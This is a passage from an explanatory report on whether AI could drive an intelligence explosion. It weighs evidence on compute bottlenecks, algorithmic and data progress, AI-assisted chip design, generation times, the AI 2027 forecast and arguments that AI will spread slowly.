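A ceiling would prevent acceleration from continuing indefinitely, but it would not rule out a short burst. Suppose that σ is 0.8, the weights are equal, and λ and β have their earlier illustrative values of 0.6 and 0.4. Efficiency has been doubling once a year when a company suddenly gets unlimited automated researchers. Effort rises 16-fold and progress becomes 5.3 times as fast, so the next three doublings take less than 11 months in total. But effort can't rise any further and ideas keep getting harder to find, so after about three years and six doublings, progress is back to its original pace.

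### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They first worked out what different values of σ would imply for a company that had automated its research but couldn't get more chips. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the returns count only in proportion to labour's share of the work, which is why Ho and Whitfill's estimates fell by two thirds when they allowed for fixed compute. If σ is below 1, growth becomes explosive only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. If ideas did get easier to find, even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

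Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They compared this change with the change in compute per employee, and estimated that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, was 2.58. At that value, labour could easily replace compute, so a shortage of compute for experiments would not stop a takeoff.

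Their second calculation assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, since a test on a model the size of GPT-2 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. They therefore counted how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could afford, instead of how much compute it had. Each of these experiments became more expensive over the period, because the models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. This calculation gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

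The same data therefore support both sides, depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu see a problem with the first calculation because, if it were right, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the answer so much. The second relies more heavily on poor data. No company had published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The method can work even if a third is wrong, as long as the real ratio was constant. Assuming a constant ratio also keeps the number of large experiments constant in the data, so the second estimate can't capture how companies changed that number when prices changed.

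The ratio probably wasn't constant. OpenAI's research spending rose between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 while its final training run shrank, so the balance can shift quickly, although this happened after the period the study covers. The study's staff numbers include people in sales and operations, many of its wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites, and it relies on guesses about which chips each company was using. It also covers only four companies. These problems make it more useful for identifying what researchers need to find out than for estimating σ.

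### Algorithms that need large computers

Even if automated researchers could find better algorithms without many experiments, those algorithms might not help much on a fixed supply of chips. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had produced this gain.

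The researchers began with a small modern transformer and removed one improvement at a time, such as a newer way of representing word order, to see how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, made training 7.9 times as efficient at that scale. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so estimating progress that way can exaggerate it.

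Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, even an early transformer would have been about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM.

The other gain that depended on scale came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later DeepMind researchers found that size and data should grow at the same rate. The correction made little difference to small models, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 budgets.

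Together they can account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, the transformer and the corrected balance make up 88% of it. At the much smaller budget of 10^16 arithmetic operations, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from two inventions that became more valuable as companies bought more chips.

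This is strong evidence that past progress would have been slower with fixed compute. A company that stopped adding chips would keep the gains it already had from the transformer, but those gains would stop growing. Estimates of r that attribute those gains to research effort are therefore too high when applied to a software takeoff.

The size of the correction is less certain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from far smaller models. Developers have also spent years learning to scale transformers, and similar work on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or anything else developed since 2023.

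Cunningham and colleagues also question whether the pattern would continue. Companies may have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If they could use only the chips they already owned, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well without more compute, as university researchers with small budgets already do. Automated researchers could be given the same goal, but nobody knows how many such algorithms are left to find.

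### Getting more from each experiment

One reply from people who expect a software takeoff is that researchers can learn about large models by experimenting on small ones, which takes less compute. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that more research could improve the methods. If a test with a thousandth of the compute were as informative as a full-sized one, a company could run a thousand times as many tests with the same total.

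But a single improvement of this kind would only raise the limit. In Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, extrapolating from experiments a thousandth of the size doesn't affect whether growth becomes explosive, as long as that fraction stays the same. To remove the limit, researchers would have to keep finding ways to reduce that fraction.

The mistaken advice of 2020 also shows how extrapolation can fail. The OpenAI researchers based their conclusion partly on models that were too small, and the error mattered more as models grew. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in their smallest comparisons, so a small test would have been enough to reveal its advantage. They warn that other valuable algorithms might look useless, or even harmful, until someone tries them at scale.

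Another reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can train a model as good as last year's with half the compute, and so run twice as many experiments at that level. But Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't remove the bottleneck if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. A company that uses its efficiency gains to build a better model with the same compute would still need as much compute as before for a full-sized test of the next one. It could instead make its final runs smaller and test more ideas, but then its best model would improve more slowly.

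Better judgement could also reduce the number of wasted experiments. Claude Opus 5.5's advantage over human experts in TasteVal is direct evidence that better thinking can replace some compute, but that advantage may not hold in experiments that need thousands of chips instead of one.

Some useful work needs almost no experiments. AlphaEvolve could measure the speed of a new kernel in moments, and Chan and colleagues mention approaches that rely less on compute and advances that require no experiments. Such work could continue during a compute shortage, but the improvements that take the least compute to test may also run out first.

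These replies give good reasons to doubt that σ is close to zero, but they don't show that it is above 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute "mixed", even though most of their paper argues for taking an intelligence explosion seriously.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress may also include more than better algorithms. Researchers can't observe this progress directly, so they usually estimate how much models have improved and subtract the part that extra compute explains. They count whatever remains as better algorithms, including any gains from better training data.

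Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Anson Ho of Epoch AI has made a similar case. Companies have learned to remove poor web pages, write better examples and design better practice problems, which lets a model reach the same score with less compute.

Better web text appears to have played a smaller role, based on the figures in Gundlach and colleagues. In one large comparison, most of the older collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while DCLM's creators claimed a tenfold gain for their newer collection. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of three is 11% of the 22,000-fold improvement, and a factor of ten is 23%. These figures exclude post-training data, on which companies now spend heavily. Gundlach and colleagues add that more recent collections could have a larger effect,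 citing a September 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

If Millidge and Ho are right, the data and algorithm mechanisms partly overlap. An estimate of r for "algorithms" would partly measure the work of people who collect, filter and write training material, and automated researchers could reproduce that progress only if they could also do this work. Filtering is easy to automate, because a model can rate pages, but Cunningham and colleagues think it probably gives only a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about post-training data, since AI could help design new practice problems. Reed's objection would then apply to the software loop itself wherever those problems need information from the outside world.

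A compute shortage would also affect work on training data. Denain and Wu count synthetic data generation as part of research compute, so writing and checking training material would compete with experiments for the same chips. A company would therefore not escape the shortage by shifting its effort from algorithms to data.

### Measuring the bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill proposed several experiments in 2025 that could replace some of these guesses. One is the comparison, described earlier, of old and new algorithms on old and new data. Another would compare many algorithms at a range of sizes to find out how far small tests can be trusted. A third would measure the need for compute by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovered. Ho and Whitfill acknowledged that only a few companies could afford the largest of these tests.

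Researchers have since done some of this work. Gundlach and colleagues tested how algorithms behave at different sizes, though only with small models and without varying the data. METR tested AI agents on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues infer from contributors' estimates that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less, but the agents made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run. It also seems to show a shortage of ideas more than of compute, because the budget covered both chips and the model running the agents, and spending more on both hardly helped.

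The randomised budgets would test σ most directly. Cunningham and colleagues were still asking for such an experiment in September 2026, and suggest using AI agents instead of human teams to make it cheaper. Their idea of asking managers about doubled staff or compute would reveal little. With equal weights in the CES formula, doubling the staff raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and managers couldn't reliably judge such a small difference.

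Cutting compute sharply would give a clearer answer. A team with its usual staff but only 1% of its usual compute would keep about 2% of its research effort if σ is 0.5, 5% if it is 0.8, 10% if it is 1 and 30% if it is 2. A company could run this test on groups of agents for a few weeks, and cut both labour and compute for other groups to see how much of the drop came from the smaller scale of the research. It would then have to test the groups' best ideas in a much larger training run, because discoveries that worked only on small models would make compute look less necessary than it is.

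## Ricursive Intelligence: the argument that AI will design its own chips

A company that is short of computing power can look for better chips as well as better algorithms. AI already helps design chips, and some people expect a feedback loop in which AI designs better chips, those chips are used to build better AI, and that AI designs the next chips. Two former Google researchers, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to build this loop.

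The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that by January 2026 the company had raised $335 million at a $4 billion valuation, though it had fewer than 10 employees. Ricursive plans to start by helping other companies design chips faster. Later it may build its own chips and train its own models on them. According to Peddie's *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*, the company's pitch is to cut chip design from years to weeks. Radical Ventures, one of its investors, describes the loop in *Ricursive Intelligence* as "rapidly compounding performance gains". Div Garg, who runs another AI start-up, told the Times that systems for improving AI "work well for very specific tasks" but are very far from working without people.

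Ricursive's latest published result is Ripple-65B Preview, a language model released in November 2026. It is a general-purpose variant of the model behind the company's chip design platform. According to Ricursive's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*, changes to the model's design and training data let it predict code as well as the public recipe the company started from, with as little as one-sixteenth of the compute. This is a gain in the software loop. Ricursive's engineers designed the model to suit Nvidia's existing chips, and most of the design changes came from other groups' published research. The company reported no new chip and didn't measure how much the model improves chip design, so Ripple is not yet evidence that the hardware loop works.

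### From a specification to a data centre

A new chip goes through about seven stages before it can run AI.

| Stage | What happens | Can better design software shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the chip's processors, memory and connections | Partly |
| Logic design | Engineers write code that describes the circuits in detail | Yes |
| Verification | Simulations and proofs check the circuits against the specification | Yes |
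| Layout | Engineers and software position the circuits and route the wires | Yes |
| Manufacture | A factory prints the circuits on silicon, layer by layer | Only indirectly |
| Packaging | Another plant cuts out the chips, joins them to memory and tests them | Only indirectly |
| Installation | Technicians put the chips into servers with power, cooling and networks | No |

The design stages overlap, and verification continues through most of them. Good verification can also save time in the factory, because engineers who find a serious mistake after manufacture may have to correct the design and have the chip made again.

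### AlphaChip: layout as a game

Goldie and Mirhoseini became known for AlphaChip, a system for the layout stage that they developed at Google. They and their colleagues described it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). A chip contains some large blocks, many of them memory, and a vast number of tiny logic circuits. Their positions determine the length of the wires between them. Longer wires slow signals and use more energy, and if too many wires cross the same area, they may not fit.

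AlphaChip treats the problem as a one-player game. The board is a grid laid over the empty chip, and each move places one large block. Once all the large blocks are placed, a conventional program arranges the small circuits around them, and the system scores the result by its estimated wire length and crowding. AlphaChip learns from these scores by reinforcement learning. There are more than 10^2500 ways to arrange 1,000 parts on 1,000 squares, too many to try them all, but AlphaChip can train on earlier chips and apply what it has learned to a new one.

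The *Nature* paper reported that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, who needed months. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its TPUs.

Other researchers questioned whether AlphaChip was better than existing layout software. In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They tested Google's public code, after reconstructing parts Google had not released. A commercial tool generally produced better layouts, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help.

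Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that this was not a fair test. They said the San Diego team had not first trained the system on other chips, had given it much less computing power, had stopped its training too early, and had tested it on circuits for older manufacturing technology. They also pointed out that Google had used AlphaChip's layouts in real products.

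The missing practice is a serious objection, since learning from earlier chips is one of the method's main advantages. But Google's use of the layouts shows only that they were good enough to manufacture. Another tool might have done as well, just as other design software also found AlphaEvolve's improvement to a TPU circuit. An independent team could settle the question by testing AlphaChip, after it has practiced on earlier chips, against the best conventional tools on the same modern circuits with the same computing budget.

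### Nine months, and then two weeks

More recent AI systems also help with logic design and verification. In June 2026 OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. They had taken nine months to get from the initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. An advanced chip usually takes 18 to 24 months or longer, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. OpenAI says AI helped its engineers explore possible designs and shortened each round of design, measurement and verification. In November OpenAI added that its models had improved circuits inside Jalapeño and were doing the same for AMD hardware.

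It is unclear how much of the time saved was due to AI. Shilov (2026), in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*, noted that the companies had disclosed few details. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, took the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but credited OpenAI's heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and strong team as well. Broadcom's long experience with custom chips probably helped too.

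Jalapeño also completes only part of the loop. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that the chip runs finished models and isn't designed to train new ones, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia. The chip could let OpenAI run more automated researchers, but it wouldn't make them more capable.

In August the start-up Architect Labs announced a chip design called Redwood. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the rest in under two weeks. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports in *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* that Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as one of Nvidia's small computers for robots and similar devices. This projection comes from tests on an FPGA, a general-purpose chip that engineers can rewire to behave like a new design. Another AI-designed processor, Frostbite,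 did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional one. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that this result also came from tests before manufacture. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on 15 tasks for which AI had not tuned the software.

### How much time instant design would save

If design takes 18 months and manufacture, packaging and installation take another 12, one turn of the loop takes 30 months. If AI reduced the design time to zero, a turn would take 12 months, so the loop would run 2.5 times as fast. The table also shows cases in between, on the assumption that layout takes three of the 18 months and that each turn doubles the chips' performance.

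| What AI achieves | Design time | Full turn | Speed of the loop | Improvement over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 months | 30 months | 1 | 16-fold |
| Instant layout | 15 months | 27 months | 1.1 | 22-fold |
| Design in half the time | 9 months | 21 months | 1.4 | 52-fold |
| Design in two weeks | 0.5 months | 12.5 months | 2.4 | 780-fold |
| Instant design | None | 12 months | 2.5 | 1,000-fold |

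Over a decade, faster design would make an enormous difference. But once AI has cut design to two weeks, speeding it up further can save at most those two weeks. Even instant layout would make the loop only about 11% faster if the other stages stayed the same.

Companies can start designing one chip before they have installed the previous one, so new chips may come out more than once per cycle of the feedback loop. This doesn't shorten the cycle, because a chip can't help design its successor until it is running. The AI that designs the successor may improve in the meantime through better software, but that improvement is part of the software loop.

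The later stages also take time. OpenAI had early test results for its Jalapeño chip in June 2026, but planned to start deploying it only late in the year.

### Ord's result on generation time

Ord shows how much depends on the length of a turn, which he calls the generation time. In the growth equation introduced earlier, improvement is continuous, so each small gain immediately starts to produce more. In reality, someone has to finish training a model or making a chip before it can contribute to the next one. Ord therefore treats progress as a series of steps. If T₁ is the time the first turn takes, T₂ the second and so on, then the time needed for n turns is

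T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

If no turn can take less than 12 months, at most ten turns fit into ten years. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability after ten years is finite, however large the gains. A fixed generation time, or any lower limit on it, therefore rules out growth to infinity in finite time.

Growth becomes infinite only if the turns shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Turns of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. The gains must also add up to infinity, though they don't have to get larger. Ord gives an example in which each gain is smaller than the last, but growth still becomes infinite because the turns shrink fast enough. In another, the gains grow extremely fast, but growth never becomes infinite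 because the turns shrink slightly too slowly.

Ord illustrates the effect with a 1985 model of chip progress by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI running on those computers takes over the research. After the first doubling, the AI thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the ones after it take six months, three months, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point speed in the model becomes infinite.

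The result is very different if part of each doubling can't get shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, one for research and one for manufacture and installation. Research time still halves with each doubling, so it never totals more than two years, but manufacture and installation take another year every time. Ten doublings then take almost 12 years, compared with less than four in Solomonoff's version.

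Ord's result doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. If each turn of the loop took 12 months but chips became 2 times faster in the first turn, 4 times in the second, 8 times in the third, and so on, they would be more than 32,000 times as fast after five years. A takeoff also doesn't require ever-increasing gains. Ord points out that AI research running steadily at ten times its old pace would produce a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even without further acceleration. A loop that turns once a year could produce a fast takeoff only if each new generation of chips brought several years' worth of ordinary progress.

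Some loops have much shorter turns. Ord says they range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same. Redwood may be an example. Architect Labs says that models running on Redwood have found ways to improve it, and calls this recursive self-improvement. Engineers can rewire an FPGA without a factory, and the company says that most changes to the specification take less than 48 hours to implement. But rewiring can't add circuits to the FPGA, so once the AI has found the best design that fits, further progress requires a better chip.

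### Better chips and more chips

AI could increase computing power by designing better chips or by helping to produce more of them. Forethought estimates how far each feedback loop could go before reaching physical limits, and how likely each is to accelerate on its own.

| | Better chips | More chips |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | Research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | Mining, building factories and running them |
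| Main delay | Months to adapt factories and many months to print the chips | Years to build factories |
| Chance of accelerating by itself | About 65% | About 80% |
| Room for growth | About a million-fold | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Like Forethought's other estimates, these are rough, and the probabilities don't account for human obstacles. The million-fold figure depends on chips getting close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Forethought expects only about a 100-fold improvement from the current type of chip. If performance doubled every year, a 100-fold improvement would take less than seven years and a million-fold improvement about 20. The number of chips could grow another billion-fold if solar panels in space captured all the sun's energy.

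The 65% estimate is based partly on the history of chip research, where r was about 5. Forethought expects r to be lower when only research labour increases, but still above 1. The returns to research may therefore be higher for chips than for AI software, even though each round of improvement takes much longer.

A better design also takes time to affect a company's total computing power. Forethought estimates that factories need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. If a company doubles its number of chips in a year and the new ones are twice as fast as the old, its computing power triples. It would have doubled with the old design, so the faster design makes the total only 50% higher.

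Eventually these delays could become much shorter. Forethought notes that a population of fruit flies, each with its own small brain, can double within days, and takes this as a sign that factories might one day reproduce very quickly. Forethought acknowledges that this doesn't show they could make general-purpose chips at that speed.

### Fast layout and slow factories

Supporters of the chip argument often present faster design as evidence that the loop has already begun. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), calls chip design a new closed loop of recursive self-improvement because AI is cutting design time from the usual 18 to 24 months to less than a year. Faster design is progress on the hardware mechanism, but designing the same chip sooner doesn't make it better. New chips improve AI only after companies have made and installed enough of them to train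 or run better models. The argument is weakest when its evidence is AlphaChip, which speeds up only one design stage.

The rest of chip design may also be harder for AI to learn than layout. Huxiu's article itself points out that chip companies hold most real designs, which makes the designs hard to use as training data. A wire-length score for a layout is much easier to obtain than records of how engineers chose an architecture and why earlier versions failed.

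People often object to predictions of an intelligence explosion on the grounds that chip factories take years to build. This is a good objection to the claim that AI could quickly multiply the number of chips. It is weaker against the claim that AI could quickly improve chip designs, because existing factories can make many of the new designs. Forethought says that factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, although producing large numbers takes much longer. More radical improvements may need new machines, which would bring back some of the longer delays.

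A software loop runs on existing chips, so the objection applies to it only if research would stall without more computing power. The evidence on this is mixed.

### If the software loop fades

In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software progress accelerates until AI has made software about 1,000 times as efficient, then slows down. Better chips and new factories then bring further progress, which is slower at first but later becomes extremely fast. In another scenario, software progress never accelerates by itself, and an intelligence explosion begins gradually, only once AI can also design chips and build factories.

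Hardware could also restart software research that had run short of computing power for experiments. If experiment compute limits research effort, doubling that compute doubles the limit. New chips may also make new kinds of algorithms practical. Forethought therefore expects the loops to help one another even if they don't all speed up at the same time.

A large software explosion could instead produce AI good enough to shorten the delays in chip-making, so the hardware loops would already be fast when they began. Today's factory schedules would then be a poor guide to how long the later stages would take.

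The order also affects who would control AI. According to Forethought, a software explosion would give most power to whoever already owned the chips and the best algorithms, most likely companies in the United States. Better chips would also require cooperation from suppliers in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that depended on building factories could favour countries that expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

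### Evidence from finished chips

Evidence for the hardware loop would have to come from chips used in data centres. Companies could publish how long each chip generation took, from the first design decision to large-scale use, and how much time went into each stage. They could also compare AI-designed chips with conventionally designed ones made in the same kind of factory, so that better manufacturing wasn't mistaken for better design.

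To measure AI's contribution, a company could give two similar teams the same specification and budget but let only one use its newest AI. It could then manufacture both designs, using small test chips to keep the experiment affordable, and compare their speed, energy use and cost. The company would also have to show that the computing power from the new chips made its AI better at designing the next one, and repeat the comparison over several generations. Growing gains, or progressively shorter design cycles, would be evidence of acceleration.

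Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times for training models. Similar figures for chips would show whether the stages that design software can't shorten are getting faster. In the earlier example, instant design reduces each turn of the loop to 12 months. If AI also cut manufacture, packaging and installation to three months, the loop would run ten times as fast as it did at the start.

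## AI 2027 and the reply that new technology spreads slowly

Hospitals, law firms and governments may take years to start using AI, however quickly it improves its own software or chips. People often raise this point against *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario in which AI research accelerates inside a single company and leads to superintelligence within about a year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that AI will spread slowly, but most of their evidence concerns the wider economy, whereas the scenario starts with a company using its own AI.

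### Inside OpenBrain

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, a leading American company called OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026, its models speed up its progress on algorithms by 50%. A year later, progress is three times as fast as it would be without them.

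In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027. The 200,000 copies of its new model do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because research involves more than coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of past AI progress to algorithms and half to extra compute, so they expect AI to improve only about twice as fast overall. By September 2027 a new model is better at AI research than any human, and algorithms improve 50 times as fast.

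Model collapse is a poor objection to AI 2027 because, in the scenario, OpenBrain filters its synthetic data for quality and pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates how long each step would take human researchers without AI help or additional training compute. It then shortens these times by applying a speed-up that grows as AI improves.

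| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Human research needed to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best engineer, faster and cheaply | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best AI researcher, faster and cheaply | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
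| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best human's | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 times | None | April 2028 |

The steps add up to 118 years of human research, which AI completes in about 13 months. The 13-month figure depends heavily on the last two speed-ups. If AI never made research more than 25 times as fast, the last two steps alone would take more than four and a half years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

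### How they chose the speed-ups

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because people would still wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They estimate the other benefits separately. For example, giving the most valuable project all the chips for a while might speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and avoiding wasted compute by 1.2 to 2. All the factors together give a speedup of 5.8 times, which they lower to 5.

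The same method gave a speed-up of 417 for superhuman AI researchers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. They started again by imagining that every employee worked 30 times as fast, with a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies and extrapolated to 22% with a thirtieth of the compute. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives a speed-up of about 7. They then adjusted for having more workers, for making all of them as good as the best, and for the risk that copies share the same blind spots, which brought the estimate to 26. Another estimate, based on a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, came to 24.

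Because there were no superhuman researchers to survey, Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated the higher speed-ups from how much they think the best human researchers outperform typical ones. One of their sources was a survey of eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The estimate of 19 years is also sensitive to a guess. They assume that it takes ten years of human research at the 2025 pace to automate a typical researcher at the company, and another five to match the best one. Total research would then have grown by half, from 10 years to 15. They define a superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best human as the best is above the typical one, counting in doublings of ability. Total research therefore has to grow by half twice more:

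15 × 1.5² ≈ 34 years

That is 19 more years. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 60 more years.

The estimate also assumes high returns to research. It implies that each doubling of research effort produces about four doublings in the value of AI's work. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9, though these estimates measured training efficiency, which leaves out some gains in ability.

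### Criticism, and the November forecast

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that the parts of research AI doesn't speed up will limit the overall speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this when they turned a 100-fold speed-up in coding into a fivefold speed-up in research. The objection is stronger against the later speed-ups. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes one way AI could make research 2,500 times as fast on limited compute. It would take four improvements, any one of which would be a remarkable achievement: choosing experiments ten times as well, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would otherwise waste half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute per experiment.

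Nathan Lambert makes a related criticism in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He thinks such large speed-ups would require research to be limited only by coding and computing efficiency. He argues that researchers also look through data, build intuitions and launch large training runs on a hunch. A commenter replied that the forecast accounts for this, since its speed-up from coding is only fivefold and the 25-fold one applies only to AI that beats people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. The commenter thought even the fivefold speed-up was too high and suggested threefold.

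These criticisms do address automated researchers, the mechanism behind the scenario. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition, because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The same month, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecast's model and predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

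The forecasts have since moved earlier again. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

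The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect superhuman AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. Previously, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their main evidence is METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before.

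METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario.

The estimate is uncertain. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests were. It also concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public report does not include the supporting evidence. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, so the index may show faster progress than people would see in other kinds of work.

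### From invention to adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They divide a technology's path into three stages, which the legal review site Jotwell illustrates with examples from law. Building a better language model is invention, making a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation.

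Adaptation can be the slowest part of a technology's spread. *AI as Normal Technology*, You On AI Field Guide's summary of the argument, explains that electricity took decades to change industrial production because factory layouts, supply chains and the workforce all had to change together. Safety causes further delay. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied hospital tools that predict conditions such as sepsis but often fail in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from cases like these, and from the self-driving cars described earlier, that AI will take decades to transform most fields, even if language models keep improving quickly.

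People can also be slow to use a better model they already have. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had been using its reasoning models each day. This is weaker evidence for a delay of decades, since a company can make the better model the default.

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their argument to self-improving AI. Narayanan told O'Reilly that they don't think recursive self-improvement "will be an exception to these patterns". In a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving itself. For example, a better model still couldn't treat patients in a hospital that refused to use it. They don't claim that AI progress will stop, and they say they don't know what will follow the more advanced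 AI their essay describes.

### One company is enough to begin

Even if law firms took 20 years to adopt AI, OpenBrain could automate its own research. AI 2027 includes slow adoption in its scenario. The US military starts working with OpenBrain in late 2026, but procurement rules delay its use of the company's AI. OpenBrain also keeps its next two models to itself at first, and only about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know everything the first one can do.

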